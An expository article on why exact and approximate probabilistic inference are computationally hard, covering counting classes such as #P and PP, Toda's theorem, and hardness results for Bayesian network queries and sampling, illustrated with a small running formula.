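# The computational hardness of probabilistic inference and counting for AI agents

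## Counting problems and the classes #P and PP

Probabilistic inference means calculating how likely something is, given a model of the world and an agent's observations. In complexity theory, which studies how the resources a calculation needs grow with the size of the problem, exact inference is generally as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody has a fast algorithm for such counting, and few researchers expect one. The same difficulty arises when an agent plans under uncertainty, and when somebody wants to steer or audit a trained generative model.

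A world with n yes/no variables has 2^n possible states, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it happens. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of a network whose n nodes each fail with probability 1/2. The chance that a route survives from one end to the other is the number of failure patterns that leave such a route open, divided by 2^n. With 300 nodes there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an agent would need a faster method than checking them one at a time.

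### A formula small enough to count by hand

Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3)

An assignment sets each variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. One satisfying assignment is easy to find, since setting all three variables to true works. Counting all of them requires considering two cases. If x2 is true, both brackets are true regardless of the other variables, which gives 4 assignments. If x2 is false, x1 and x3 must both be true, which gives 1. So 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, and an agent that considers all 8 equally likely should give the formula a probability of 5/8.

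When a variable's true and false values are not equally likely, the count becomes a weighted sum. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) calls this weighted model counting. If each variable is true with probability 0.9, the same two cases contribute 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.81, so the formula is true with probability 0.981.

Splitting on x2 avoided listing all eight assignments. But in a long formula whose clauses share many variables, each split can leave two subproblems nearly as large as the original, and the work may double with every variable.

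### Polynomial time, reductions and completeness

An instance is one input to a problem, such as a specific formula or network. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the instance's length, n. When n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. Polynomial time is the usual standard of "fast" partly because the choice of machine hardly affects which problems can be solved in polynomial time. The textbook chapter *#P-completeness* advises readers who don't know Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to think of C programs instead.

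P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that solves A using a solver for B. Theorists call this solver an oracle, a subroutine whose running time is not counted. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to B, and complete for the class if B is also in the class. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would imply P = NP.

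### Counting can be hard where finding is trivial

Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, introduced the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") for problems of counting the solutions to an efficiently checkable condition. The standard example is #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a given formula. #SAT is #P-complete because the usual proof that SAT is NP-complete translates a checking procedure into a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the certificates the procedure accepts, so the count is preserved.

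People were surprised that counting stays #P-complete for problems in which finding a solution is easy. The permanent of a matrix is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. For a matrix of zeros and ones, it equals the number of ways to pair off two groups when only some pairs are allowed. Fast algorithms find one complete pairing, yet Valiant proved that counting the pairings is #P-complete. He also stated that counting solutions is #P-complete for formulas in which every clause (every bracket) joins two unnegated variables with "or", as in the running example. Setting all variables to true always satisfies such a formula.

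Part of the argument fits in a paragraph, namely why losing negation does not make counting any easier. Take F = (x1 or not x2), which 3 of its 4 assignments satisfy. Let y1 and y2 stand for "x1 is true" and "x2 is true", and z1 and z2 for "x1 is false" and "x2 is false". Now write G = (y1 or z2) and (y1 or z1) and (y2 or z2). G contains no negation, but it has 8 solutions, because it allows absurd ones in which x1 is both true and false. Let H be the condition that at least one such absurdity occurs: (y1 and z1) or (y2 and z2). H contains no negation either, and "G and H" has 5 solutions. Subtract, and 8 − 5 = 3 is the count for F. The same trick works for any formula, so a solver that handles only negation-free formulas, with two calls and a subtraction, counts the solutions of all of them. (Getting down to two variables per clause takes more work, and Valiant did it in a companion paper.)

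A construction in Arora and Barak helps explain why totals are so informative. Deciding whether a directed graph contains a cycle takes linear time. The construction replaces every edge with a small gadget that offers 2^m parallel routes, so a cycle through k edges becomes 2^(mk) different cycles. Once m is large enough, the longest cycles outnumber all the others combined. Anyone who could count the cycles in the new graph could therefore tell from the total whether the original graph had a cycle through every node, which is an NP-complete question.

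Some counting problems have fast exact algorithms. Kirchhoff found in the nineteenth century that a determinant gives the number of spanning trees of a graph (the ways to connect all its nodes without forming a loop). Such cases are exceptions, and *#P-completeness* lists only a handful of non-trivial ones.

### Majority questions and the class PP

The answer to a #P problem is a number, but most of complexity theory concerns yes/no problems. John Gill's 1977 paper on machines that toss coins introduced the matching yes/no class, PP. A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time computation with random coin tosses outputs yes on more than half of the possible toss outcomes exactly when the right answer is yes. The standard PP-complete problem is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a given formula. Its completeness follows from the combined work of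 Gill and Simon. For the running example, the answer is yes, because 5 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula.

Some writers ask for "at least half" instead. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) shows that this choice makes no essential difference for general formulas, but that the "at least half" question becomes easy when clauses have bounded length.

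An algorithm can find the exact number of solutions to a formula by asking a majority solver many well-chosen yes/no questions. Suppose F has n variables and the algorithm needs to know whether F has at least s solutions. To turn this into a majority question, it first builds a second formula on the same variables with exactly 2^n − s solutions, which is easy to do. It then combines the two formulas using one new variable. When the new variable is false, F must hold, and when it is true, the second formula must hold. The combined formula has 2^(n+1) assignments, and its number of solutions is the count of F plus 2^n − s. This total is at least 2^n, half of all assignments, exactly when F has at least s solutions.

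Binary search finds the count using this device. In the running example, the first question is whether the count is at least 4. The padding is 4 and the total is 9 out of 16, so the answer is yes. For "at least 6", the padding is 2 and the total is 7, so the answer is no. For "at least 5", the padding is 3 and the total is exactly 8, so the answer is yes, and the count is 5. In general, n + 1 questions are enough. Therefore, as Arora and Barak note, P = PP exactly when every #P problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The usual assumption that counting is hard is thus equivalent to P ≠ PP.

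### Why random trials do not settle a majority

Sampling assignments at random can take far longer than checking every one when the fraction that satisfies the formula is close to one half. Sampling works well for the running example, where the fraction is 5/8 and a couple of hundred draws would show a majority. In general, the fraction can exceed one half by as little as 1/2^n. After N draws the observed fraction typically differs from the true one by about 1/(2√N), so detecting an excess of 1/2^n takes on the order of 4^n draws. With 50 variables that is around 10^30 draws, which at a billion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Checking every assignment at the same speed takes about thirteen days.

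Thin majorities also arise from ordinary satisfiability problems. Let F be any formula on n variables, and let y be a new variable. All 2^n assignments with y true satisfy "y or F", and these are exactly half the total. The assignments with y false satisfy it only when they satisfy F, so "y or F" has a strict majority exactly when F has a solution. If F has only one solution, the majority exceeds half by a single assignment. This construction proves that NP is contained in PP. It also shows why detecting such majorities by sampling would be hard, since any method that did so reliably would solve SAT.

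Repeated trials do work for a smaller class, BPP, in which the probability of a correct answer must exceed one half by a fixed margin on every instance (a common threshold is 2/3). Taking the majority vote over many runs reduces the error exponentially. In PP, the margin can shrink exponentially as instances grow, so some encyclopedia entries are wrong to describe PP as the class of problems that enough repetitions of a randomised algorithm will solve to any desired accuracy, a description that fits BPP.

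### From NP^PP to EXP

An agent usually wants to make choices as well as estimates. NP^PP is the class of problems solvable by guessing a short answer and checking it with a call to a PP solver whose running time is not counted. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced a standard complete problem for this class, E-MAJSAT, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. The variables of a formula are split into two groups, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of one group makes the formula true for most settings of the other. In the running example, suppose the agent controls x2, while x1 and x3 are left to chance. Setting x2 to true satisfies the formula in all 4 cases, and setting it to false satisfies it in 1 of 4, so the answer is yes. According to Akmal and Williams, problems of this type remain essentially intractable for general formulas, even for an algorithm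 that can call a #SAT solver without counting the solver's running time.

PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. MAJSAT belongs to it: go through the assignments one after another, reuse the same memory each time, and keep a running tally, which needs only n + 1 binary digits. An outer loop over the agent's choices handles E-MAJSAT in the same way. EXP allows exponential time, and it contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations to pass through before it must either stop or repeat itself. With ⊆ for "every problem in the left-hand class is also in the right-hand one", the chain is

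P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

#P does not appear because its members are functions with numerical answers. It belongs level with PP, since a polynomial-time algorithm gains the same power from an oracle for either.

### Toda's theorem

SAT is the problem of deciding whether there is an assignment with some property. Other problems alternate "there is" with "for every", such as deciding whether there is a move in a game such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. The polynomial hierarchy is the collection of all problems with a fixed number of these alternations and an efficiently checkable condition at the end. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for #P can solve every problem in the hierarchy, so counting solutions is at least as hard as any of these problems.

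*A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a short proof in two halves. The first half uses randomness to reduce the whole polynomial hierarchy to questions about whether a count is odd or even. It starts from Valiant and Vazirani's result that adding random constraints to a satisfiable formula leaves exactly one solution, an odd count, with reasonable probability. If the formula had no solutions, it still has none, so the count is even.

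The second half uses ordinary counting to find how many of the random choices led to an odd count. It applies the polynomial g(m) = 3m² − 2m³ to each count m. The result is divisible by 4 if m is even and leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 if m is odd (for m = 3 it is −27, which is 1 more than −28). Each further application of g squares the divisor, to 16, then 256, and so on. After a few rounds, the divisor is larger than the number of random choices, and every transformed count still leaves remainder 0 or 1. Dividing the sum of the transformed counts by this divisor therefore leaves a remainder equal to the number of choices with an odd count.

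Arora and Barak point out that a subexponential algorithm for #SAT would yield one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, while nobody knows how to get the same result from a subexponential algorithm for SAT. If P = PP, then P = NP, because PP contains NP. But if P = NP, the hierarchy would collapse into P and exact counting might still be hard, so P ≠ PP is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP.

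### Proved hardness and conditional hardness

Of the classes in the chain above, only EXP has been proved to differ from P. P is strictly smaller than EXP, so an EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. No such proof exists for NP, PP, NP^PP or PSPACE. At least one of the steps between P and EXP must be strict, but nobody knows which. Decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for thousands of complete problems have led most complexity theorists to believe that P differs from all four. A statement such as "counting is #P-complete" therefore establishes hardness only conditionally, meaning that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if some problem in #P has none.

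All of these results, including the unconditional one for EXP, concern the worst case. They rule out, in some cases only conditionally, an algorithm that is fast and correct on every instance, but they don't establish how many instances are hard. The evidence on that is mixed. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random instances of PP problems behaved much like random instances of NP problems, which suggested to them that search heuristics that do well on SAT might also work for PP problems.

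*#P-completeness* includes a proof that computing the permanent modulo a prime is hard on average. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm were right on all but a fraction 1/(3(n+1)) of n × n matrices. To find the permanent of a particular matrix A, one could choose a random matrix R and run the algorithm on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n+1)R. Each of these, taken alone, is a uniformly random matrix, so all n + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. The permanent of A + zR is a polynomial in z of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it, and setting z to 0 gives the permanent of A. Such an algorithm would therefore give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in #P. The proof requires matrix entries that range over all the remainders modulo the prime. Whether random matrices of zeros and ones are equally hard is an open problem.

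## Exact inference in Bayesian networks

An agent with 100 yes/no variables cannot store a separate probability for each of their 2^100 joint states. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording only how each variable depends on a few others. It is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are the variables. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents. The probability of a complete state is the product of one entry from each table:

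Pr(x1, ..., xn) = Pr(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × Pr(xn | parents of xn)

*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) gives a small medical example with invented numbers. Metastatic cancer makes a brain tumour more likely and tends to raise blood calcium, as does Paget's disease. A tumour affects headaches and memory, and the result of a CT scan depends on both the tumour and the calcium. The seven variables have 192 joint states, but 18 numbers are enough to fill in the network's probability tables. With these numbers, a patient has an 8% chance of having a brain tumour. The chance rises to about 52% if the scan shows a tumour, and to about 72% if the patient also has severe headaches. The scan result and the headaches are the evidence, and calculating their effect requires adding up the probabilities of every state that agrees with them.

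Most work on inference concerns three kinds of query. A probability query is a request for Pr(h | e), the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. The most probable explanation, or MPE, is the likeliest setting of all the unobserved variables together. MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is the likeliest setting of some chosen variables, with the rest summed out. A doctor who wants the likeliest combination of cancer and Paget's disease, and doesn't care about the calcium level, has a MAP problem. (The names vary, and some older papers use "MAP" for the MPE.)

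### From a formula to a network

A simple construction turns any formula into a network. For the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), it goes as follows.

1. Give each variable a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2. These nodes, X1, X2 and X3, are fair coins.
2. Give each clause a node whose parents are the variables in it. The table contains only zeros and ones and reproduces "or", so C1 is true exactly when X1 or X2 is true, and C2 is true exactly when X2 or X3 is true.
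3. Add an output node Y with parents C1 and C2, which is true exactly when both of them are.

Only the coins are random, so each of the 8 assignments corresponds to one complete state with probability 1/8. Any state in which C1, C2 or Y has the wrong value has probability 0. Five of the 8 possible states have Y = 1, so Pr(Y=1) = 5/8. For a formula with n variables, Pr(Y=1) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n.

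An agent can also compute conditional probabilities by counting. Of the five assignments that satisfy the formula, four have x2 true, so Pr(x2=1 | Y=1) = 4/5. Before the agent learned that the formula was true, the probability that x2 was true was 1/2.

The construction has to avoid large tables because, as Huggins (2013) notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, in the hardness results a problem's size is the total size of its tables. A node with k yes/no parents needs a table with 2^k rows, so a formula with 50 clauses would give Y about 10^15 rows. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, instead use one node per logical operator and replace Y with a chain of two-input "and" nodes. Kwisthout warns that packing all n variables into a single node with 2^n values would let inference run in time polynomial in the size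 of the input, but only because the input had become exponentially large.

### Cooper's result and Roth's

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode satisfiability. In the construction above, Pr(Y=1) is greater than zero exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so an algorithm that computes Pr(Y=1) also solves SAT.

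This argument gives no information about formulas like the running example, which always have a solution. Valiant showed that counting their solutions is nevertheless #P-complete. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting stays intractable for formulas without negation, even when each variable occurs only a few times. The same holds for Horn formulas (those with at most one unnegated variable per clause), even though their satisfiability can be decided in linear time. Park and Darwiche credit the 1996 journal version of Roth's paper with showing that computing a probability exactly is #P-complete. Strictly speaking, #P contains whole-number counts, so the result applies to the probability multiplied by a common denominator, which is 2^n in the construction above.

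If P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact probabilities for every Bayesian network. Like the results in the previous section, this result is conditional and concerns the worst case.

### Why the threshold question is PP-complete

The yes/no version of a probability query is to decide whether Pr(h | e) is greater than q, given the network, h, e and the fraction q as input. Park and Darwiche credit Littman, Majercik and Pitassi (2001) with the proof that this problem is PP-complete.

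Hardness follows from the construction. With no evidence, h set to "Y = 1" and q set to 1/2, the problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, which is MAJSAT.

When every clause has at most three literals (variables or negated variables), the majority question is in P, so a reduction from it does not prove hardness. Akmal and Williams say that many papers on inference have been confused about this. The reduction above must either allow clauses of unlimited length or use the fact that q may vary. The second option works because deciding whether such a formula has at least s solutions is PP-complete when s is part of the input.

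Membership in PP requires an algorithm that tosses coins and outputs yes more than half the time exactly when Pr(h | e) is greater than q. One such algorithm goes through the network from parents to children, drawing each variable's value from its table. The result is a random complete state, drawn with the correct probability. The algorithm then outputs yes with a probability that depends on the state:

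- 1/2 if the state contradicts the evidence
- 1 − q/2 if the state agrees with the evidence and h is true
- (1 − q)/2 if the state agrees with the evidence and h is false

Adding up the three cases gives

Pr(yes) = 1/2 + (Pr(h, e) − q × Pr(e)) / 2

The algorithm outputs yes with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when Pr(h, e) / Pr(e) is greater than q. In the running example, take x2 = 1 as the hypothesis, Y = 1 as the evidence and q = 3/4. The algorithm then outputs yes with probability 33/64, which is correctly above 1/2 because Pr(h, e) / Pr(e) = 4/5 is greater than 3/4.

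A fixed number of fair coin tosses cannot produce a probability such as 1/3 exactly. The standard fix is to write all the probabilities over a common denominator and toss enough coins to pick a number up to that denominator. If the number falls outside the range, the algorithm stops and outputs yes with probability 1/2. This makes the margin smaller without changing its sign. The margin can be exponentially small even without this fix, so the algorithm shows that the problem is in PP but is not a practical way to solve it.

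### The most probable explanation

The three queries differ in how they combine searching with adding up. The table shows this for the running example, with Y = 1 as the evidence.

| Query | Answer | Work required | Threshold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of x2 = 1 | 4/5 | a sum | PP-complete |
| MPE | any of the five satisfying assignments | a search | NP-complete |
| MAP for x2 | x2 = 1 | a search, with a sum for each candidate | NP^PP-complete |

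Scoring a full explanation is easy, because its joint probability with the evidence is a product of table entries, with no sum to compute. Deciding whether some full explanation has a joint probability with the evidence above p is therefore in NP, with the explanation as the certificate. The problem is also NP-hard, because in the formula network with evidence Y = 1, some explanation has positive probability exactly when the formula is satisfiable. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (Shimony, 1994) contains the original hardness proof. According to Kwisthout, that proof shows that the problem stays hard when every variable has two values and every node has at most two parents and two children.

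So finding the best explanation is, as far as anyone knows, easier than computing its probability given the evidence. In the running example, each satisfying assignment has a joint probability of 1/8 with Y = 1, which follows directly from the tables. Its conditional probability given Y = 1 is 1/5, so computing it also gives the number of solutions to the formula, which is 5.

Kwisthout's survey lists the conditional version of the threshold question as PP-complete. The proof it cites starts from the three-literal majority problem, which Akmal and Williams later showed to be easy, but a different argument still shows that the conditional version is hard. In the formula network, some explanation has conditional probability above 1/s exactly when the formula has at least one solution but fewer than s. A formula without negation always has a solution, so a binary search over s, answering the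 threshold question at each step, finds the exact number of solutions. Valiant showed that counting solutions is hard even for such formulas, so the conditional version has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PP.

Ranking explanations also involves counting. A doctor, for example, may want to consider several diagnoses in order of probability. Kwisthout and colleagues proved that finding the k-th most probable full explanation, for arbitrary k, is as hard as any problem a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a PP oracle. The hardness comes from large values of k, because knowing which explanation is k-th in an exponentially long ranking gives information about how many explanations come before it.

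### Why MAP needs both search and counting

People often approximate MAP by finding the MPE and reading off the variables they care about, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose the coins in the running example are changed so that x1 and x3 are each true with probability 0.6 and x2 is true with probability 0.4. Given that the formula is true, the most probable full explanation has x1 and x3 true and x2 false, with joint probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The best explanation with x2 true has joint probability 0.144. But the formula is true whenever x2 is true, so the four explanations with x2 true add up to 0.4, while the only one with x2 false contributes 0.216. The MAP answer for x2 is therefore "true", with conditional probability of about 0.65, although x2 is false in the MPE.

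Choosing the most likely value of each variable separately doesn't work either. Suppose a machine has broken down because exactly one of three equally suspect parts is faulty. Each part is fine with probability 2/3, so choosing separately gives "all three are fine", which is impossible. Park and Darwiche use this kind of diagnosis to motivate MAP, since an engineer wants the most likely combination of faults and doesn't care about the signals between the parts.

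If the coins are again fair, finding the MAP value of x2 takes two counts. Setting x2 to true leaves four satisfying assignments, so Pr(x2=1, Y=1) = 4/8, and setting it to false leaves one, so Pr(x2=0, Y=1) = 1/8. In general, k yes/no MAP variables have 2^k possible settings, and scoring each one requires summing over all the other unobserved variables. A nondeterministic algorithm can solve the threshold version by guessing a setting and checking its score with one call to a PP oracle, so the threshold version is in NP^PP.

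Park and Darwiche prove that the problem is also hard for this class by a reduction from E-MAJSAT, which asks whether some setting of one group of variables makes a formula true for most settings of the others. They build the formula network, make the first group the MAP variables and take Y = 1 as the evidence. If a setting of the k MAP variables makes the formula true for a fraction f of the remaining assignments, its joint probability with Y = 1 is f/2^k. This probability is above 1/2^(k+1) exactly when f is above 1/2. In the running example, with x2 as the only MAP variable, the threshold is 1/4. The joint probability is 1/2 for x2 = 1, which is above the threshold, and 1/8 for x2 = 0, which is below it.

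Limiting the number of MAP variables or summed-out variables makes MAP easier only if the limit is severe. When the number of MAP variables grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of variables, an algorithm can try every setting and call a PP oracle for each. When the number of summed-out variables is that small, every sum is short and the problem is in NP. But Park and Darwiche show that a limit such as the square root of the total doesn't help, because adding enough irrelevant variables to a hard network makes it satisfy the limit. They also prove that MAP remains NP^PP-complete with no evidence and with every table entry arbitrarily close to 1/2, conditions under which sampling easily estimates ordinary probabilities.

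In some networks, computing the sums is easy but searching for the best assignment is hard. A polytree is a network that has no loops even when arrow directions are ignored. MAP on polytrees is NP-complete, even though scoring a candidate assignment on the polytrees used in the hardness proof takes linear time. Park (2013), in *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods*, proves this with a network that represents picking one clause of a formula at random, then checking the variables one at a time and recording whether any has satisfied that clause. For a given assignment, the probability that the clause ends up satisfied is the fraction of all clauses that the assignment satisfies. In the running example, this probability is 1/2 when only x1 is true and 1 when only x2 is true. Finding the best assignment therefore solves MAX-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying as many clauses as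 possible.

### Simpler and richer ways to describe a model

Inference can remain hard even when a network uses fewer logical connectives. The formula network uses both "and" and "or", and formulas in general also use "not". Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, studied networks in which every variable is either an independent coin or a logical combination of other variables. They found that inference is PP-complete even when "and" is the only connective allowed, and also when "or" is the only one.

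A network whose definitions contain no negation can still encode the running example, because the query can set variables to false. Let Z1, Z2 and Z3 be fair coins that stand for "x1 is false", "x2 is false" and "x3 is false". Define V1 as "Z1 and Z2" and V2 as "Z2 and Z3", so that each is true when the corresponding clause fails. The formula holds exactly when V1 and V2 are both false, which has probability 5/8. The same method works for any formula whose clauses join two unnegated variables, so Valiant's hardness result covers these networks too.

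If the query sets variables only to true, inference in these "and" networks takes polynomial time. For V1 and V2 both to be true, all three coins must be true, so the probability is 1/8. In general, an algorithm can list the coins that must be true and multiply their probabilities. Inference in the same network can therefore be easy or hard, depending on which values the agent observes.

The hardness results also assume that the network is part of the input. Cozman and Mauá cite a result by Darwiche and Provan that threshold queries on any one fixed network can be decided in polynomial time, because the network can be compiled in advance into a form that answers them quickly. This is of limited help to an agent with a single large model of the world, because compilation can take exponential time and produce an exponentially large form, and the theorem treats both the time and the size as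 constants.

Richer languages can make inference even harder. Dice is a programming language for discrete probability models. Its programs can toss weighted coins, call functions and condition on observations, but cannot use recursion. Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020), in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, state that inference in Dice is PSPACE-hard. One reason is that functions let a short program describe an exponentially long computation. Suppose each of n functions calls the next one twice, once with a new variable set to true and once with it set to false, and joins the two results with "or" or "and". "Or" then represents "there is", and "and" represents "for every". Such a program can evaluate a formula with any number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. It needs no coin tosses, so the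 extra hardness comes entirely from how compactly the language can describe a model.

Holtzen and colleagues nevertheless report that Dice performs exact inference on programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables, including a real-world program 1.9 megabytes long. Dice reduces inference to weighted model counting, compiles each function once into a compact diagram, and reuses that diagram wherever the program calls the function. The diagrams stay small when most parts of a program affect one another through only a few variables.

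## Approximate inference and sampling

An agent rarely needs an exact probability, so it might try to avoid the hardness of exact inference by estimating it. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error the agent can accept and on what it has observed.

An estimate of a probability p has absolute error ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε, and relative error ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). The two requirements are similar for a probability such as 5/8 but very different for rare events. If a pump fails with probability one in a million, an estimate of 0 has an absolute error far below 0.01 but does not satisfy any relative error bound. Relative error is the stricter standard because p is at most 1, so an estimate with relative error ε also has absolute error at most ε.

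Algorithms that use random numbers can fail by chance, so their guarantees include a second number, δ, and hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Forward sampling without evidence

Forward sampling draws random complete states from a Bayesian network, parents before children, as in the proof that threshold queries belong to PP. The fraction of N such states in which h is true is an estimate of Pr(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the estimate misses by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

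N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 18,400 draws are enough. This number does not depend on how many variables the network has, although each draw takes longer in a larger network. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 draws, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies the total by 100.

This guarantee holds for every network and needs no unproved assumption. It doesn't contradict the PP-completeness of threshold queries, which require far more accuracy. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that with an absolute error below 1/2^(n+1), an algorithm could round its estimate to the nearest multiple of 1/2^n and recover the exact count. Sampling is far too slow to reach that accuracy or to detect a thin majority.

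Nobody knows whether a deterministic algorithm can do as well. A network of two-input logic gates can represent any randomised polynomial-time computation, so a deterministic polynomial-time estimator with absolute error 0.1 would prove that P = BPP. Kwisthout claims such an estimator for networks in which every node has few parents, arguing that the random numbers need to be independent only within groups as large as a node's set of parents. That much independence doesn't seem to be enough. For example, let x1 and x2 be fair coin flips, and let x3 be true when exactly one of them is true. Any two of the three are independent, but the number of true values is always even. With three fully independent flips, it would be even only half the time, and two gates with two parents each can detect the difference.

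### The cost of rare evidence

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to handle evidence. It draws complete states as before, discards those that contradict the evidence, and measures how often h is true in the rest. The agent now needs 18,400 draws that match the evidence. Suppose the evidence consists of twenty symptoms, each of which half of all patients have, independently of the others. Its probability is 2^-20, so about one draw in 1,048,576 matches and the agent needs about 19 billion draws. At a million draws a second, that takes more than five hours, and with forty such symptoms it would take over 600 years.

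Likelihood weighting avoids discarding draws. It fixes the observed nodes at their values, samples the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observed values given their sampled parents. This works well when the weights are similar. But in the formula network with evidence Y = 1, the weight is 1 if the sampled assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so likelihood weighting does no better than rejection sampling. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) states that both methods require exponential time on inferences conditioned on rare observations.

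The number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability being estimated, so planning how long to sample requires already knowing something about p. Even deciding whether p is above zero, and so whether any finite number of draws is enough, is NP-hard.

### Why approximation is NP-hard in general

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities on every network unless P = NP.

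Cooper's proof also shows why approximating a probability to within a relative error is hard. In the formula network, Pr(Y=1) is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. A relative error guarantee requires the estimate to be zero when the probability is zero and positive when it is positive, so an algorithm with any such guarantee, even a factor of a billion, would solve SAT. This holds even when no variables are observed as evidence.

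Conditioning on evidence makes it hard to estimate probabilities even to within a fixed absolute error. If an algorithm could estimate conditional probabilities with an absolute error below 1/2, we could use it to find a solution to any satisfiable formula. We build the formula's network, take Y = 1 as the evidence and estimate the probability that x1 is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability is not 0, so a satisfiable formula has a solution with x1 true. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the true probability is not 1, so a satisfiable formula has a solution with x1 false. We fix x1 accordingly, simplify the formula and repeat for the remaining variables. If the formula is satisfiable, the resulting assignment satisfies it, and checking an assignment is easy.

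In the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), three of the five solutions have x1 true. An estimator with error 0.45 could return 0.2 instead of 0.6, which would lead the procedure to set x1 to false. This is harmless because the formula still has solutions with x1 false. All of them have x2 true, so its probability is now 1, the estimate is at least 0.55, and the procedure sets x2 to true. Either value of x3 then works.

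An agent that estimates every probability as 1/2 has an absolute error of at most 1/2. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every network. Randomness is unlikely to help because, as Huggins notes, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with such a guarantee would imply that NP is contained in RP. RP is the class of problems with randomised polynomial-time algorithms that never answer yes wrongly and, when the correct answer is yes, answer no at most half the time.

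Roth showed that approximate counting is also intractable for most of the restricted formulas he studied, which include formulas without negation. The running example shows how this can happen even when finding a solution is trivial. Replace each variable with m copies, and each clause with all m² clauses that join a copy of its first variable to a copy of its second. If any copy of x1 is false, every copy of x2 must be true. The variables with at least one false copy must therefore never share a clause, and each of them can have its copies set in 2^m − 1 ways. With m = 10, the count is

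1 + 3 × 1,023 + 1,023² = 1,049,599

Nearly all of this total comes from the last term, which counts the solutions where x1 and x3 both have false copies. Even a rough estimate of the total therefore shows that at most two of the original variables can be false together. Finding this maximum for an arbitrary formula of this kind is NP-hard.

### Networks without extreme probabilities

The hard networks above have zeros and ones in their tables, which let them behave like logic circuits. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that a variant of likelihood weighting is efficient on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. The local variance bound, B, measures how extreme the probabilities are. Each value of each node has a ratio, which is the largest probability the node's table gives that value divided by the smallest. B is the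 largest of these ratios, and it is infinite in a formula network.

Rare evidence alone doesn't make a network hard by this measure. If three observed symptoms each have a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 regardless of their parents' values, rejection sampling would keep at most one draw in 125 million. In likelihood weighting, every weight lies between 0.001³ and 0.002³, so no weight is more than eight times another and a moderate number of samples gives a good relative estimate. The algorithm can estimate Pr(h, e) and Pr(e) separately, then divide the first by the second to get Pr(h | e).

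With k observed nodes, the weights can differ by a factor of B^k, or about a million when B = 2 and k = 20. The theorem therefore also requires the number of observed nodes to be small. Kwisthout reports that without this limit, approximation with any absolute error below 1/2 is NP-hard for every B above 1. Many weak observations can together be as informative as one decisive observation. He also notes that B needs to be bounded only at the query and evidence nodes, so the rest of the network may contain deterministic logic.

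Dagum and Luby also give a deterministic version that runs in subexponential time, of the form 2^((log n)^d), where d grows with the depth of the network. But the 1997 result does not extend to finding the best explanation. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or even approximating the best explanation remains NP-hard when all probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

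### Counting by repeated halving

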